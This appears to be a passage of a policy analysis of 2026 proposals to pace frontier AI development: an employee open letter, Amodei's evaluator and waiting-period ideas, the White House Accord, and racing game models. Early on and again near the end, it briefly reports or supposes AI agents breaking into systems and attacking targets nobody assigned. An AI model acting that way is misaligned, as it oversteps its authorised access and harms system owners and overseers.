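The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, including senior executives, signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research (quoted in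 thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*).

This is a request for the means to slow down, in case that becomes necessary. People could sign it and still expect their own company to continue at full speed.

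Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, because the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents, according to Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Since then, AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had given them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to do economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought that even one or two extra years of alignment research, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

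1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

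Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Only the other two steps would limit what rivals do, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". But he later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Fudenberg and Koh list Hassabis as another supporter. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had taken a different position a month before the essay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him on the importance of "actions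 that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Musk's version of pacing could even make a joint slowdown harder. If companies keep researching at full speed but release less, their internal systems move further ahead of what rivals can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, lengthening this gap makes cheating more attractive.

### Whether anyone could check

Amodei gave a good reason for letting evaluators in. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

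By early December, the evaluators were only partly in place. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI had announced that it was allowing at least some form of them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi credits the companies for letting evaluators in, but says the companies aren't providing the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

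A separate METR review of Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn with good access. METR interviewed staff and saw test scores for unreleased models. It concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate ranges from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that someone looking only at public models could have argued that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. A rival or regulator watching only public releases could therefore miss an acceleration of this size.

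Anthropic removed a lot from the published report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. This is a difficulty for any joint slowdown, because evaluators checking a developer's speed may have to learn what makes it fast, and rivals who learned the same thing could speed up. The evaluators could publish only their final estimate, but then everyone else would have to trust them.

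OpenAI proposed a simpler measure in November. It published the perplexity of its base models over time and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's average uncertainty about the next word (or piece of a word) equals that of a choice between eight equally likely options. If all developers used the same text, and no model had been trained on it, a sudden fall in perplexity would reveal a jump in ability. But base models haven't yet had the training that turns them into agents, so a developer could make fast progress in that later training without changing the published number.

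### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel about legislation, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants Congress to require audited risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and to limit how soon developers can use a new AI model to help build its successors. After training a model that advances the frontier, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on more capable models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exemption for safety work.

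Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer needs 90 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. If it could do nothing without the latest model, a 60-day wait to use each new model would lengthen the cycle to 150 days. In practice, its staff would keep working with the previous model, so the delay would be shorter. The rule therefore limits how quickly developers can use one improvement to make the next, but not how much research they can do.

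It is still the most definite limit in any of these proposals, and an evaluator with access to a company's records could check it. The hardest part would be deciding what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides that for itself.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, has an internal team make sure these controls work, hires an independent auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

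The Accord is voluntary, though it says it may make sense to turn the steps into law. It doesn't require companies to publish the audits, so a company could fail one without its rivals or the public finding out.

Gan applied the racing model to the Accord and found that it wouldn't slow the race. It doesn't limit speed, so each laboratory gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more safety work. Gan tested this by raising the share of computing that all three laboratories spend on safety:

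| Computing spent on safety | Capability research while racing | Chance of catastrophe while racing | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

The laboratories undo part of the gain by racing faster, as they do in this model when safety research becomes more productive. A fall from 75% to 54% would still be a large improvement, slightly larger than the fall one of the three laboratories achieves in this model by almost stopping its capability research. But it requires five times as much safety work, and the Accord sets no minimum for that work. Gan's model may exaggerate how much faster the laboratories would go, because its laboratories don't count the revenue they lose. In the last row, safety and capability research together use all the computing and leave none for customers, which no real company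 would accept.

Even if the four layers became law, companies could still develop as fast as they liked. The Accord is good evidence that competitors can agree on safety procedures, but only weak evidence against premise 5, because none of the signatories had to slow down.

### Objections to slowing down together

Some critics think the companies want regulation to keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti reports the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), but thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reports criticism from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, after Amodei's second essay. Le Pogam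 argued that companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules. He also objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down.

The suspicion has some basis. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in the autumn would have overridden much state law, although Amodei now says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. But the waiting period would mainly hold back whoever is ahead. A start-up that makes videos would never have to wait, and a company six months behind the leader could use the time to catch up. Audits and risk reports are a better example of what Le Pogam fears, because a small developer would find them harder to afford.

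Keeping competitors out might also make the race less dangerous. In Gan's model, a race between two laboratories is considerably safer than a race among three. But customers would probably pay higher prices and a few companies would have more power, so someone who worries mostly about concentrated power could reasonably reject this approach.

Competition law is a more practical obstacle. When rivals agree to delay better products, they come close to agreeing to restrict output, which the law forbids. Gan notes that the US Department of Justice judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Even the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, though they deal only with safety controls. An agreement on the pace of development would be riskier, which helps explain why Amodei wants the government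 involved. A law would also bind companies that refused to join.

The strongest objection is that China might not follow. Amodei himself calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. He says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, yet he hopes for one or two extra years of safety research. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a delay that long would erase the lead.

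But they might not keep up that speed, because followers learn partly by copying, such as by training their models on a leader's answers, and they can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. Amodei wants to widen the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by preventing the theft and copying of models. This could allow a slowdown in the United States, but it may also make China less willing to join one.

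All these plans need help from the US government, which has refused to slow AI development. Trump said so in late September, just before signing the Accord. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States will stay ahead of China. For now, this refusal strongly supports premise 5, because a binding American rule would normally need the president's signature.

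### The race between states

Many people who want the United States to race accept that AI is dangerous. They think it would be worse if China built the most powerful systems first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace this view to four assumptions:

1. It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all the others.
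3. Every nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing already or probably will.

They dispute the second and the fourth, but first argue that racing is a bad idea even if all four are true, because it raises the risk of a catastrophe that would also ruin the winner. Misaligned AI is one of the dangers they list. Another is that a country might start a war to stop its rival from reaching AGI, and better alignment techniques wouldn't prevent that.

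Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives. Safety tests are also of little use to a country that won't stop when a model fails them. And treaties, laws and public debate take time, however good the models are.

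They illustrate the argument with payoffs for one of two states. Only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

| Outcome for one state | If racing pays | After counting the extra dangers | After doubting the decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other state races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

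In the first two columns, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the last column, it still does better by racing if its rival races, but gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true in the strict sense, but a state still never does worse by racing. The payoffs therefore don't show that a state should hold back unless we add their claims that racing provokes the rival and that cooperation brings extra benefits. They also mention that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, but they leave this out of the numbers. If a joint race were bad enough to score below 0, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

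They doubt the second assumption because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. A state that is slightly behind could steal the leader's model, train a copy on its answers or sabotage the leader's data centres. If they are right, the United States could lose some of its lead without losing its independence, which weakens the main objection to slowing down. Their doubt would be less convincing if self-improving AI could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. They reply that such rapid progress would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI.

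They dispute the fourth assumption with evidence from 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers gave away many advanced models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, American talk of winning a race could start one. This is a good argument against assuming that China will race, but it matters less for the companies, which have been competing with each other regardless of what their governments intend.

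Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider two ways to stop a rival from racing. One is deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. They think it might gain time, but it could lead to war, and better algorithms would eventually let a state do without the large data centres that are the easiest targets. They prefer agreements with inspections and penalties, such as severe economic sanctions. Compliance would be hard to verify, since AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, has been broken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a good case that both countries should want an agreement, but they don't show that one is achievable or estimate how likely it is.

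The United States announced a dialogue with China on 25 September, which is a modest start. It provides for talks about advanced AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, and does not limit either country's development of AI. The next exchange was due by November, but a brief search found no report that it had taken place. The channel could still be very useful if, for example, one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems and the first country's government had to explain that this wasn't an attack.

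### What the chief executives' support is worth

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players who would all be better off slowing down but who each gain by racing. A chief executive in that position could sincerely call for a common rule and keep racing until it arrived. The same call could come from one who would slow down as soon as rivals did, or from one who expected no rule and only wanted to look responsible.

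The public support is therefore moderate evidence that chief executives believe premise 4 (that a developer that holds back loses to one that doesn't), because they ask for limits that would bind their rivals too. It is little evidence that the premise is true, since they may be overestimating what they would lose. Even Anthropic has sent mixed signals about this. According to a critic's list relayed by thezvi, Anthropic said after the Accord that "you can't do safety from second place". But thezvi also reports that Amodei admits in his second essay that a company can lead others towards better practices from second place.

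Agreeing with an essay requires almost nothing of a company, and the companies' conduct changed less than their statements. METR was still reviewing Anthropic's accelerating development when Amodei published his first essay. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Neither company broke a promise by doing so, since nobody had agreed on a limit.

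Anthropic has since postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and it didn't wait for rivals to do the same. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

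The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume. But it believes the delay was real, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the documents for its share sale, where a false statement would have legal consequences. The delay is small compared with the acceleration METR found. A developer working twice as fast as before could stop for half of every year and still make as much progress as it used to.

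Amodei came closer to measuring what a company loses by holding back a model. He wrote in October that by withholding Mythos from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That supports premise 4 a little, though he was estimating his own company's loss and didn't say how many customers it lost. It would be better evidence of willingness to slow down if a chief executive whose company was clearly ahead backed a law, with penalties, that delayed its own next model.
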